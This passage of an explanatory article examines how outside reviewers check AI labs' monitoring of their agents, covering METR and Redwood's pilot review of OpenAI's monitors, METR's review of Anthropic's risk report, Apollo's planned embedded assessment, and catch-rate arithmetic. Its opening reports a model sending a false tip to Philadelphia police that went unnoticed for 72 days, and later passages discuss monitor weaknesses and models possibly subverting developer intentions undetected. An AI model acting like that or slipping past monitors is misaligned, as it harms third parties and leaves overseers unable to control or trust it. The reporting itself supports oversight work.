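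Anthropic's review of its agents' activity has been slower. The unintended actions that the company disclosed on 9 October included a false tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. Diario TI doesn't report whether a monitor had read that session, so the tip could be either a monitor's miss or harm in a session that no monitor read. In either case, a report on July's record written at the end of August would have left it out.

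### What outside reviewers have been able to check

METR and Redwood's review is the most detailed outside check of OpenAI's monitoring so far, but it was a pilot. Each organisation sent one researcher, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. METR first wrote in its notice that OpenAI had fixed all of them, but corrected this on 29 October because one fix was still under way. The reviewers have not verified the fixes.

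A review like this can prove that a monitor has a weakness, but it doesn't measure the monitor's miss rate. In three weeks, skilled attackers might find five flaws in a monitor that catches nearly all ordinary misbehaviour, or none in a monitor that often misses it.

Anthropic has had two such reviews. A METR researcher tested part of its monitoring for three weeks early in 2026 and found several weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. In October, METR reviewed the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR agreed that the risk was low but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to the safeguards. On that view, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the monitors work. It will also be less reassuring as the models become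 more capable, even if the monitors work equally well.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. The team will assess, among other claims, whether OpenAI's models have ever tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

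The number of attempts that could have gone unnoticed depends on the share that monitors would catch. If monitors would catch 90% of attempts and found none in the activity they read, we can be 95% confident that it contained at most one. If they would catch only 10%, it could have contained as many as 28. Apollo plans to publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. If the catch rate is removed, readers who learn that no attempts were found won't be able to tell how many there could have been.
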